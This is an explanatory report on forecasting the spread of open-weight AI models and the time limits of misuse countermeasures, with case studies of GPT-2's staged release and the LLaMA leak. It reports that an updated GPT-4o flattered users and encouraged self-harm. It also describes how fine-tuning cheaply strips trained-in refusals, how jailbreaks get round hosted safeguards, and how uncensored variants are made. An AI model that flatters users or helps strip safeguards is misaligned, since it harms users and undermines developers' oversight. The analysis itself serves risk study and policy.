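# Forecasting how open-weight AI models spread, and how long misuse interventions still work

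## From published weights to misuse: the stages and the points where one can act

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers have published open-weight language models, image generators and speech recognisers, and companies, universities and hobbyists build on them. People who want to commit fraud or break into computers can download the same files, which the developer cannot recall. Forecasting the spread of open-weight models means estimating how fast copies and altered versions multiply after a release, and how soon they reach someone able to do harm with them. These estimates matter because most countermeasures can prevent a meaningful share of misuse only for a limited time, called the countermeasure's window.

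### What publishing the weights gives away

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Training is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing and gives the recipient most of what that money paid for.

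A developer can also let people use a model without handing over the weights. Users may reach it through a chat application, or through an API, an interface by which other software sends requests to the developer's servers. Some developers go further and let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little more on examples of their own. In all these arrangements the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Publication ends that, even where the developer keeps the training data and code private, as most do. (For that reason "open-weight" describes most of these releases better than "open source".)

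*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the host of a model can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards, investigate, and shut the model down. The host loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August, because copies were already on other people's machines.

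Safeguards also lose much of their effect once a model can be downloaded. Many are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person running the model can leave them out. Refusals that the developer has trained into the weights come with the download, but fine-tuning can remove them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Developers have since tried to make refusals harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues report that even the best of these newer defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders attack them. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the versions that others make from it.

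A little control over a model remains after its weights are published. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that many people run open models on commercial hosting platforms, which know what models they serve and could help a developer watch for abuse. Customers of closed models have also overridden safety training, by using fine-tuning services, but the provider can at least detect this and close the account.

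### From announcement to harm

Suppose a developer builds a model, Heron, that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Heron and the dates below are invented, but each stage has counterparts in real releases.

| Date | Stage | What happens | Countermeasure that acts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March | Training | The developer builds Heron | Safeguards trained in |
| 1 March | Announcement | The developer publishes test results and lets forty security firms try the model | Staged release |
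| 1 April | Hosted access | Anyone with an account can send requests | Staged release, with monitoring and bans |
| 1 June | Publication of the weights | Downloads begin | Gated access |
| 3 June | Quantised copies | Volunteers post compressed versions | Takedown from hubs |
| 14 June | Derivatives | Volunteers post altered versions, one of them without refusals | Takedown; a corrected version |
| 1 July | Effective access for a criminal group | The group's engineer has Heron working on rented servers | Patches to the software under threat |
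| 1 October | Effective access for an amateur | A small version runs on a gaming computer | Patches to the software under threat |
| 10 November | Harm | The group breaks into a hospital | Backups and recovery |

A derivative is a model made from a released one by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or compressing it. Quantised copies are compressed derivatives that store each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. They appear early because compressing a model takes far less work than retraining it. An uncensored variant is a derivative whose makers have deliberately removed the refusals. Effective access is the point at which a particular actor can use the capability, so its date differs between actors. The criminal group reaches it one month after publication and the amateur after four months.

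In this example, an adoption curve (cumulative downloads or derivatives by time since release) would start on 1 June, so it would leave out the three months in which the security firms could already work with Heron. It also would not show the two dates on which misuse became practical, because a person may download a model and never get it to run, or run it and have no victim in mind.

Real developers separate these dates too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then opened hosted access, and published the weights last. A thief or a careless partner may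 also leak the weights before any publication date. And if the criminal group finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's refusals, it can misuse Heron through the hosted service from 1 April, at the risk of a ban.

### What each countermeasure can still change

Safeguards that must survive in the weights have to be added before release. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for a later user to recover. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, worked on this with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. However, a model that never learned a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it when the user supplies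 a textbook. Nobody has established that filtering works for hacking, where the harmful knowledge is closely tied to ordinary defensive work.

Staged release means publishing a model in steps, by size or by audience, to leave time for study and defence. It uses the interval between announcement and publication, three months in Heron's case. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 statement by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, describes the work for each step. Defenders who get early access look for weaknesses and repair them. Vetted defenders who can fine-tune the hosted model build tools that detect attacks. Monitored public access then lets the developer see how people misuse the model while it can still intervene. If no one does this work during the interval, staged release only postpones the problem.

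With gated access, the developer or download site checks applicants' identities before giving them the weights. This reduces the number of people who get the weights directly, but anyone who passes the check can share the file with people who were never checked.

Takedown happens later, on the hubs where people look for models, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can find a copy that someone has kept or posted elsewhere. If the hub deleted Heron's uncensored variant on 20 June, the amateur might well give up, but the criminal group has an engineer who can make another.

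The developer can also publish a corrected version. UK AISI pairs this with takedown. Halting downloads slows the old model's spread, and a safer replacement makes it obsolete sooner. The replacement helps only if users want it. Businesses that built products on Heron will often switch, though nobody can make them. Someone who values the old version for its flaw has good reason to keep it, so a corrected version should work better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

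People call releasing a corrected version of a model "patching" it, and they use the same word for repairing a browser that a model could attack. But a corrected model leaves every old copy as dangerous as before, whereas a repaired browser is safe from that particular attack whichever model the attacker runs. It is clearer to call the new model a corrected version and keep "patch" for repairs to software or institutions that someone might attack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a similar distinction between interventions that modify an AI capability and adaptation by the society around it, and they want adaptation to get more attention.

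Patches in this wide sense include screening by DNA synthesis companies, which can refuse to make dangerous sequences, and offline backups that let a hospital rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. They are the only countermeasures in the table that are no less effective once copies of a model are everywhere. But they are slow, because even software has a patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, and institutions usually take longer to change than software. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-enabled harm.

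### Why the time available differs between actors

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts potential users of a released model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on tools that others have made, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can rework the whole model, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to a model developer's. Questions of timing need only three broader groups: opportunistic users, who take what is easy to find; capable misusers, who can adapt a model and carry out an attack with it; and defenders.

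Capability in this sense depends on the crime. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An excellent programmer who knows no biology may be able to do harm with Heron but not with a model that excels at virology.

Opportunistic users wait for other people to do the work, so anything that makes a model harder to find or run delays them. Takedown can therefore remain effective against them for a long time, though falling costs eventually end this. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner observes that a given level of capability often needs a world-class computing cluster at first but runs on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

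Measures aimed at the model itself stop working against capable misusers on publication day or very soon after, because one copy is enough for them. The largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which keeps this group small at first. But Tse and colleagues stress that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and post the result, after which ordinary users need only download it.

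Defenders need time before the others arrive. Toner calls this the "adaptation buffer", the interval between when a capability appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. Heron's security firms have four months before the criminal group can use the weights, but only one month if the group jailbreaks the hosted service on its first day. The firms also have the harder task, because they have to deal with every flaw an attacker could use, and an attacker needs only one.

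When the first model with a new capability is closed, the buffer depends largely on the open-closed gap, the time until an open-weight model performs comparably. For cyber capabilities, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Even ten months is short for an organisation that replaces its software once a decade. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported the institute's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare.

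### Counting harm against what people could already do

Suppose another open-weight model, as good as Heron at finding flaws, had been available since May. It would be a substitute, meaning another model, or another route to a model, that gives an actor an adequate version of the same capability. Deleting every copy of Heron would then prevent very little, because the criminal group would use the other one. Kapoor and colleagues developed a method that accounts for substitutes. They define the marginal risk of open models as the risk of deliberate misuse that these models add to what closed models and older technology already make possible.

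In the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, assessors first identify the threat and the people behind it, then establish how much of the harm occurs without open models and what defences exist. After that, they look for evidence of additional risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six.

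They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found it already considerable in 2024, because users could fine-tune an image generator on a particular person and some generators ran on a phone. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged it low, because attackers had possessed suitable tools for years, defenders had the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals were using open models for this. They said they were assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption has held up poorly. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Mythos is a closed model, so this is not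 evidence of harm from open weights. But open models trail closed ones by months, so the 2024 judgement is not a sound basis for decisions today.

Developers now use the method when deciding whether to release a model. Before publishing its model Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and compared them with open models already in circulation. The altered versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

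The strongest objection is that each release changes the baseline for the next. The next developer will now measure a release against Inkling, among other models. Suppose that each of ten successive releases raises the number of successful attacks by 3 per cent over the previous level. Every release passes a test that tolerates 5 per cent, but after the tenth there are 34 per cent more successful attacks than at the start. Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both raise this problem. Zhang adds that a comparison needs a baseline everyone agrees on, which is hard to get.

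Despite this objection, marginal risk is still the right measure for some questions. The moving baseline is correct for deciding whether Heron is worth taking down this week, because that depends on what else misusers could turn to this week. Judging whether a society is becoming easier to attack requires comparison with a fixed date, so Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

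Estimating how much time a countermeasure has left requires three quantities, each adjusted for available substitutes. The first is how soon usable copies and derivatives reach new people, which download records partly capture. The second is the share of those people who are capable misusers. Download counts don't measure this share, since a hundred thousand downloads could include five such users or five hundred. The third is how quickly those under threat learn of a danger, produce a patch and get it installed. Estimates of all three would give the chance that defenders act first.

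## GPT-2 in 2019: nine months of staged release

In the best-known staged release, OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps over nine months in 2019. GPT-2 was a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls the episode the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. It is unusually well documented. OpenAI described what it did during the delay, and several people who copied GPT-2 in the meantime described their methods and costs. These accounts make it possible to work out how much of the delay kept the capability from other people.

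### Four models in 264 days

GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, or parameters. On 14 February, OpenAI published the smallest model and a technical paper, but withheld the three larger models, the training code and the training data. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

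| Date in 2019 | Days since announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 0 | OpenAI publishes the 124-million-parameter model |
| Early May | about 80 | OpenAI publishes the 355-million model and offers the larger ones to selected partners |
| By 31 May | 106 at most | Researchers in Seattle describe Grover, a model of GPT-2's full size |
| June | 107–136 | A student in Munich announces his own copy of GPT-2 |
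| 20 August | 187 | OpenAI publishes the 774-million model |
| 20–31 August | 187–198 | Researchers at Brown University publish OpenGPT-2, a copy at full size |
| 5 November | 264 | OpenAI publishes the 1.5-billion model |

OpenAI did not present this schedule in February. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, explaining that the pauses would let people assess each model and the effects of publishing it before the next one came out. In August, OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) that misuse of the third model or a partner's findings could still change its plan for the fourth.

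### What OpenAI did with the time

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported on the work done between the stages in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Most of them were OpenAI employees, so the paper is largely the company's assessment of its own policy.

OpenAI made agreements with four research institutions after long negotiations. Under the standard terms, a partner reported every four weeks and sent OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a broad survey of large models, later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly because auditors may otherwise fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results.

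In a Cornell University study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believe news stories written by GPT-2. They had three sizes of the model continue the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody selected the best stories. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, though the full model produced more stories with top marks.

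OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to publish the full model. A weakness of this marginal-risk argument is that each release moves the baseline. The 774-million-parameter model served as the baseline only because OpenAI had published it eleven weeks earlier. The difference from the 355-million-parameter model was more than four times as large.

Three terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. They generated about 50 texts from each copy, starting from the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The texts quickly took on the vocabulary of their sources, and a clustering program could largely sort them by ideology. The researchers had not yet tested whether readers could tell these texts from real propaganda. They found that fine-tuning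 made the texts much harder for an existing detector to catch. They thought the detector was still useful because it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so an account would be suspicious if even one or two per cent of its posts were flagged. This is true only if false alarms are much rarer than one per cent, which their sample was too small to establish.

OpenAI's own best detector was about 95 per cent accurate at telling the full model's text from human writing, in tests where half the samples were human. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy, because most text online is genuine. If a platform receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, a detector that errs 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of text will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

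OpenAI watched online forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into low-skilled individuals, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded groups, such as state-backed ones. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly just after the February publicity, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. The people who discussed misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. This is fair evidence about the first two groups but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, very weak evidence about the third, which does not plan on public forums.

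### Who copied GPT-2, and how soon

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, the first known model comparable to GPT-2 in size and design, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Grover used GPT-2's architecture and had 1.5 billion parameters, but was trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Training took two weeks on 256 of Google's specialised processor cores and cost about $25,000, plus $10,000 to collect the data. Grover was not an exact copy of GPT-2, but it was an adequate substitute for writing fake news, and Solaiman and colleagues judged it more reliable than GPT-2 at producing believable articles.

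Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to copy GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, with Google providing most of the computing for free. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone persuaded him otherwise, but decided against it after discussions with other researchers. His copy also performed poorly, scoring 43.79 on a standard test of text prediction, where lower is better, compared with GPT-2's 18.67. In an *Addendum* he guessed that it was no more dangerous than the smallest model OpenAI had published.

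The Brown team, led by two master's students with no experience in language modelling, did publish. Their work used about $50,000 worth of computing, again supplied by Google. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported results close to the original's on most of their tests. Their post dates from August and mentions the release of the 774-million-parameter model, so it appeared between day 187 and day 198.

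OpenAI's full model therefore had no public equivalent for 71 to 75 per cent of the 264 days. For the last 66 to 77 days, anyone could download OpenGPT-2 instead. OpenAI effectively conceded this in November, when it said that others had released larger models since August and that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a complete test case.

The period in which nobody else *had* such a model was shorter. Grover existed by day 106 at the latest, 40 per cent of the way through the staged release, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. For at least 81 days, the public had no model of this size because other people chose not to publish theirs. Grover's makers gave the largest version only to researchers who applied, and Hugging Face withheld a large model of its own. *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database,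 a public catalogue of AI failures, points out that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done what the Brown replication did, which is why the database lists it. A criminal group would not have announced its copy, so the public record can give only an upper limit on how long OpenAI's exclusivity lasted.

### Was the delay worthwhile?

Many academic researchers disliked the decision from the start. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, summarised their objections the next day, writing that they saw the model as technically nothing special and the withholding as a way to get publicity. Howard himself was undecided. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he compared sudden publication to revealing a software flaw before anyone can fix it. But he expected the most serious misuse to come from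 foreign governments, which could easily pay for their own model, while their targets would have fewer tools for defence.

Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, argued more firmly for openness. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, he wrote that such models were still too weak and too hard to steer to do much damage, that a serious adversary would train a bigger one, and that researchers needed the weights to build defences. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse what they released. OpenAI had a similar aim, as it expected the problem to grow and wanted the field to practise on an early case.

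The critics were probably right about the danger of GPT-2 itself. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, although smaller versions had been public for months. The cost of making such models also fell quickly. Willison (2024) describes a program that could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI, said that a forecaster can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024). This is a serious problem for staged release, because the delay is limited and the danger may arrive after it ends.

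The claim that secrecy damaged defensive research has less support. Zellers and colleagues had found that Grover detected its own articles with 92 per cent accuracy, while the best other detectors managed 73 per cent, and they concluded that defenders needed the generators. OpenAI's later results suggest otherwise. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it beat detectors built on GPT-2 models of equal size. Detectors did need examples from the largest model, since training on a smaller model's text worked less well, but OpenAI had published such examples in May, about 250,000 for each model and setting. Outsiders did have one disadvantage. Without the weights, they could not fine-tune the full model, and the Middlebury results suggested that fine-tuned versions were the hardest to detect.

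The release had some early success in setting a norm. Besides Grover's makers and Leahy, AI21 Labs also limited its release, publishing only a small version of its text generator. But developers did not keep waiting for months. Commey compares GPT-2 with four later open-weight releases, chosen to illustrate different approaches. Three developers published the weights on the day of the announcement, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3 after eleven days. Outside that comparison, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The practice of giving selected outsiders access first survived better.

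### How long a staged release can last

Staged releases have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. But a developer cannot set the length by research needs alone, because the delay loses most of its value once others have an adequate copy and are willing to share it.

That limit was roughly predictable in 2019. Howard multiplied the computing used for GPT-2's predecessor by ten to account for the larger model, then looked up the price of renting processors. He estimated that a month-long training run would cost about $50,000, perhaps double with trial and error, and that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to succeed. Grover took at most three and a half months and cost $35,000. OpenGPT-2 took a little over six months and cost almost exactly the $50,000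 Howard had estimated before allowing for trial and error.

Training cost determines how many people can attempt a copy, but it explains little of the time they took, since Grover's training run lasted two weeks and Leahy's about one. The rest of the time went into gathering data, writing code and working out what OpenAI had not disclosed. Leahy used hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's and still failed, partly because he had to guess several training settings. The Brown students had an easier task because they could reuse Grover's code and most of its settings. They also published OpenWebText, their reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, which people were still downloading about 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Withholding details therefore delays copying, but by less after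 each successful copy, so a forecast based on how long the first copy took will overestimate the time needed to copy the next model of the same kind.

Copying today's leading models is too expensive for students but not for rival companies. The gap between open and closed models is now a better guide to how long staged release can work than the price of a single training run.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time. Let μ be the rate at which defenders put protection in place (one divided by their average time), λ the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the delay. If both times are random with constant rates, the chance that defenders finish before adversaries have a substitute and before the model becomes public is

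μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose adversaries take 190 days on average, about as long as OpenGPT-2 took, and defenders take a year. A delay of 264 days then gives the defenders a 30 per cent chance of being ready first. Doubling the delay raises this only to 34 per cent, because by then adversaries will usually have found a substitute. Keeping the delay at 264 days but cutting the defenders' average time to six months raises it to 48 per cent. Even six months would have been optimistic for GPT-2, because after nearly nine months OpenAI's best detector still made at least fifty times as many errors as the company thought acceptable in a working system.

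## LLaMA in 2023: a restricted release that leaked

OpenAI had protected the largest GPT-2 model by keeping it on its own machines. In February 2023 Meta chose gated access for its new language model, LLaMA, sending the weights to approved researchers and relying on them not to share the files. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. By the end of March people were running LLaMA on laptops, and two university teams had turned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars each.

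### Five weeks from announcement to chatbot

Meta released LLaMA to let researchers without large computing budgets study a modern language model (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case.

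| Date in 2023 | Days since announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Meta announces LLaMA and invites applications |
| About 3 March | about 7 | A user of the message board 4chan posts the weights |
| By 6 March | 10 at most | A programmer puts a full copy on a fast public server |
| About 7 March | about 11 | Meta's first takedown requests become known |
| 10 March | 14 | llama.cpp runs LLaMA on a laptop |
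| 13 March | 17 | Stanford researchers present Alpaca (cost: under $600) |
| 20 March | 24 | Meta sends GitHub a takedown notice |
| 30 March | 34 | A team from five universities presents Vicuna (cost: about $300) |
| 6 June | 102 | Two US senators write to Meta |

The 4chan user posted a torrent, a small file that lets people download a larger one in pieces from each other's computers. The programmer shawwn described what followed in an interview on 6 March. His download was going to take more than 16 hours, and while he waited, he noticed that the leaker had accidentally included the personal download link Meta had issued. He used it to download the files directly from Meta, was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour, and told everyone about the link. Meta disabled it within two hours. He then took 90 minutes to put a full copy on a storage service that, unlike most, charged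 nothing for downloads.

Meta could probably have identified the leaker from the link, but that would not have reversed the leak. Gated access becomes riskier as more people receive the files. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent.

People who had the files did not immediately have effective access. For several days, users complained on Twitter that LLaMA wrote badly. According to shawwn, the cause was poor default settings in Meta's sample code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly. He corrected the settings and published the result.

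The other obstacle was hardware. Each weight normally takes up 16 bits, so the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, fills 14 gigabytes. Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, wrote llama.cpp to run quantised copies with 4 bits per weight, which reduced the smallest model to about 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running both on his own laptop within a day. In Meta's tests, the larger of the two beat GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model 13 times its size, on most benchmarks. By 13 March other people had the smallest model working on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. LLaMA was less usable than these demonstrations suggest. The Raspberry Pi needed about ten seconds for each token (a word or part of one), so a 200-word email would have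 taken about 45 minutes.

LLaMA was also awkward to use, because it only continued whatever text the user typed. In his interview, shawwn hoped someone would turn it into an equivalent of ChatGPT and predicted that this would happen within two years at most. A good approximation arrived seven days later. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, took 175 instructions and answers written by people and had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on this material for three hours on eight processors, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, five members of the Stanford team preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small, the judges were Alpaca's own developers, and Alpaca often stated falsehoods. Still, shawwn's forecast was far too slow, because he assumed that someone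 would have to repeat the laborious training OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, and the Stanford team found that imitating a finished model's answers was enough.

The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The team claimed that the result had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's grading of answers to 80 questions, but called this evaluation "non-scientific". The figures for computation and cost are firmer evidence than the quality estimate. Training took a day on eight processors, or 192 processor-hours, compared with the 135,000 Meta needed to train the underlying model. It cost $300 on rented spare capacity that the cloud provider could take back at any time, and the team put the ordinary price at around $1,000.

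### What the takedown notices could reach

Websites that host other people's files usually remove them when a rights holder complains, because otherwise they may become liable under American copyright law. It is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, but few hosts want to test the question in court. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta's first removal requests had taken at least one user's repository offline by about 7 March. Meta told Vice that it stood by its release strategy.

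The biggest removal was on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, the script that downloaded the weights from the public copy, and argued that most of the copies other users had made of the script infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories. However, the script only specified where to find the weights. The notice also arrived more than two weeks after the leak, when Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) had already listed many projects built on the model.

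Meta could not have removed the torrent in this way, because a torrent has no central host to receive a notice. Everyone who downloads the files also passes pieces of them to others, so the weights stay available as long as someone in any country keeps a complete copy online.

Derivatives of LLaMA spread for another reason. Stanford and LMSYS could not release Alpaca and Vicuna in full without breaking LLaMA's licence, so they published the differences between the original weights and their own. If a weight was 0.42 in LLaMA and 0.45 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.03. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could add the differences to recover the derivative, but the file was useless to everyone else. LMSYS's *FastChat*, the project page for Vicuna, gives compliance with the licence as the reason, and Stanford gave the same reason for Alpaca. If LLaMA had not leaked, this method would have limited both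 chatbots to approved researchers. After the leak, it still complied with the licence, but anyone who had the torrent could recover the chatbots. Stanford had also published Alpaca's training data and code, so anyone with the leaked weights and $100 could train another version.

The notices worked better against services that ran the model for other people. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero announced on Hugging Face that Meta had asked for a hosted LLaMA demo to be removed and that the site was investigating. Such demos matter to opportunistic users, who can try a model in a browser without downloading or installing anything. The best-known closure, however, was Stanford's own decision. It shut down its Alpaca demo after a few days, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, and AI Business' *That Was Fast* noted that the data and code remained available.

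Companies also had good reason to avoid LLaMA, since a business is easy to find and has something to lose in a lawsuit. Willison expected the model to remain mostly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed the licence. LMSYS later released another chatbot, FastChat-T5, and advertised it as compatible with commercial use. The licence probably deterred companies more than the notices did, but Meta gave up this advantage in July 2023, when it published the successor, Llama 2, under terms that allowed most businesses to use it. The restrictions held back law-abiding companies and casual users for about five months, but a fraudster with the torrent could ignore them.

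### Two later cases

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Three days later Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaker had posted quantised copies, so people with powerful home computers could run Miqu at once, whereas LLaMA's users had needed about a week to reach that point. Within days others had converted Miqu back into a format suitable for fine-tuning. Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

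A few months later, Microsoft withdrew its model WizardLM 2 within hours of releasing it because its researchers had missed a required safety test. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it.

LLaMA therefore seems typical in that once a model people want is public, the developer has hours at most to withdraw it. How long gated weights stay private before they leak is much less certain. Mistral finished training Miqu in September 2023, so its customers may have kept the model private for up to four months. Famous leaks are also a biased sample, because gated models that don't leak don't make the news.

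### What people found about misuse

The day after llama.cpp appeared, Willison listed the harms he feared: spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and radicalisation. Three months later, there was little evidence that anyone had used LLaMA for these purposes. The most thorough attempt to collect such evidence was a letter to Meta from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023).

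The senators cited people who had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also cited the Alpaca demo, which closed because of wrong and troubling answers rather than deliberate misuse. Their most relevant finding was that LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son asking for money to get out of trouble, while ChatGPT refused. This shows that LLaMA could help a fraudster, but not that it had. The senators also wrote that criminals had already misused ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud, so a determined fraudster had a substitute. By the standard of marginal risk, they had not shown that the leak made matters worse.

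The lack of cases also doesn't show that LLaMA was harmless. When someone runs a model on a laptop, no company keeps a record, and a scam email carries no sign of which model wrote it. Stanford had put a hidden statistical mark in the text from its Alpaca demo, but people who trained their own copy didn't have to do the same. The senators asked Meta what it had done to track LLaMA's spread and use, but Meta had no reliable way to track either.

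A year later, the government had little more evidence. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) mentions a case in which Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. Meta had released Llama 2 deliberately, so even if the model did help, the case is not evidence about the leak.

### From the senators' letter to the policy of 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that open models help research, but argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They gave Meta nine days to explain how many researchers it had approved, whether it had assessed the risk of a leak, and whether it had considered offering access through an API. By then Meta could change only its future releases. Six weeks after the letter, it loosened access by releasing Llama 2 to anyone who accepted the licence.

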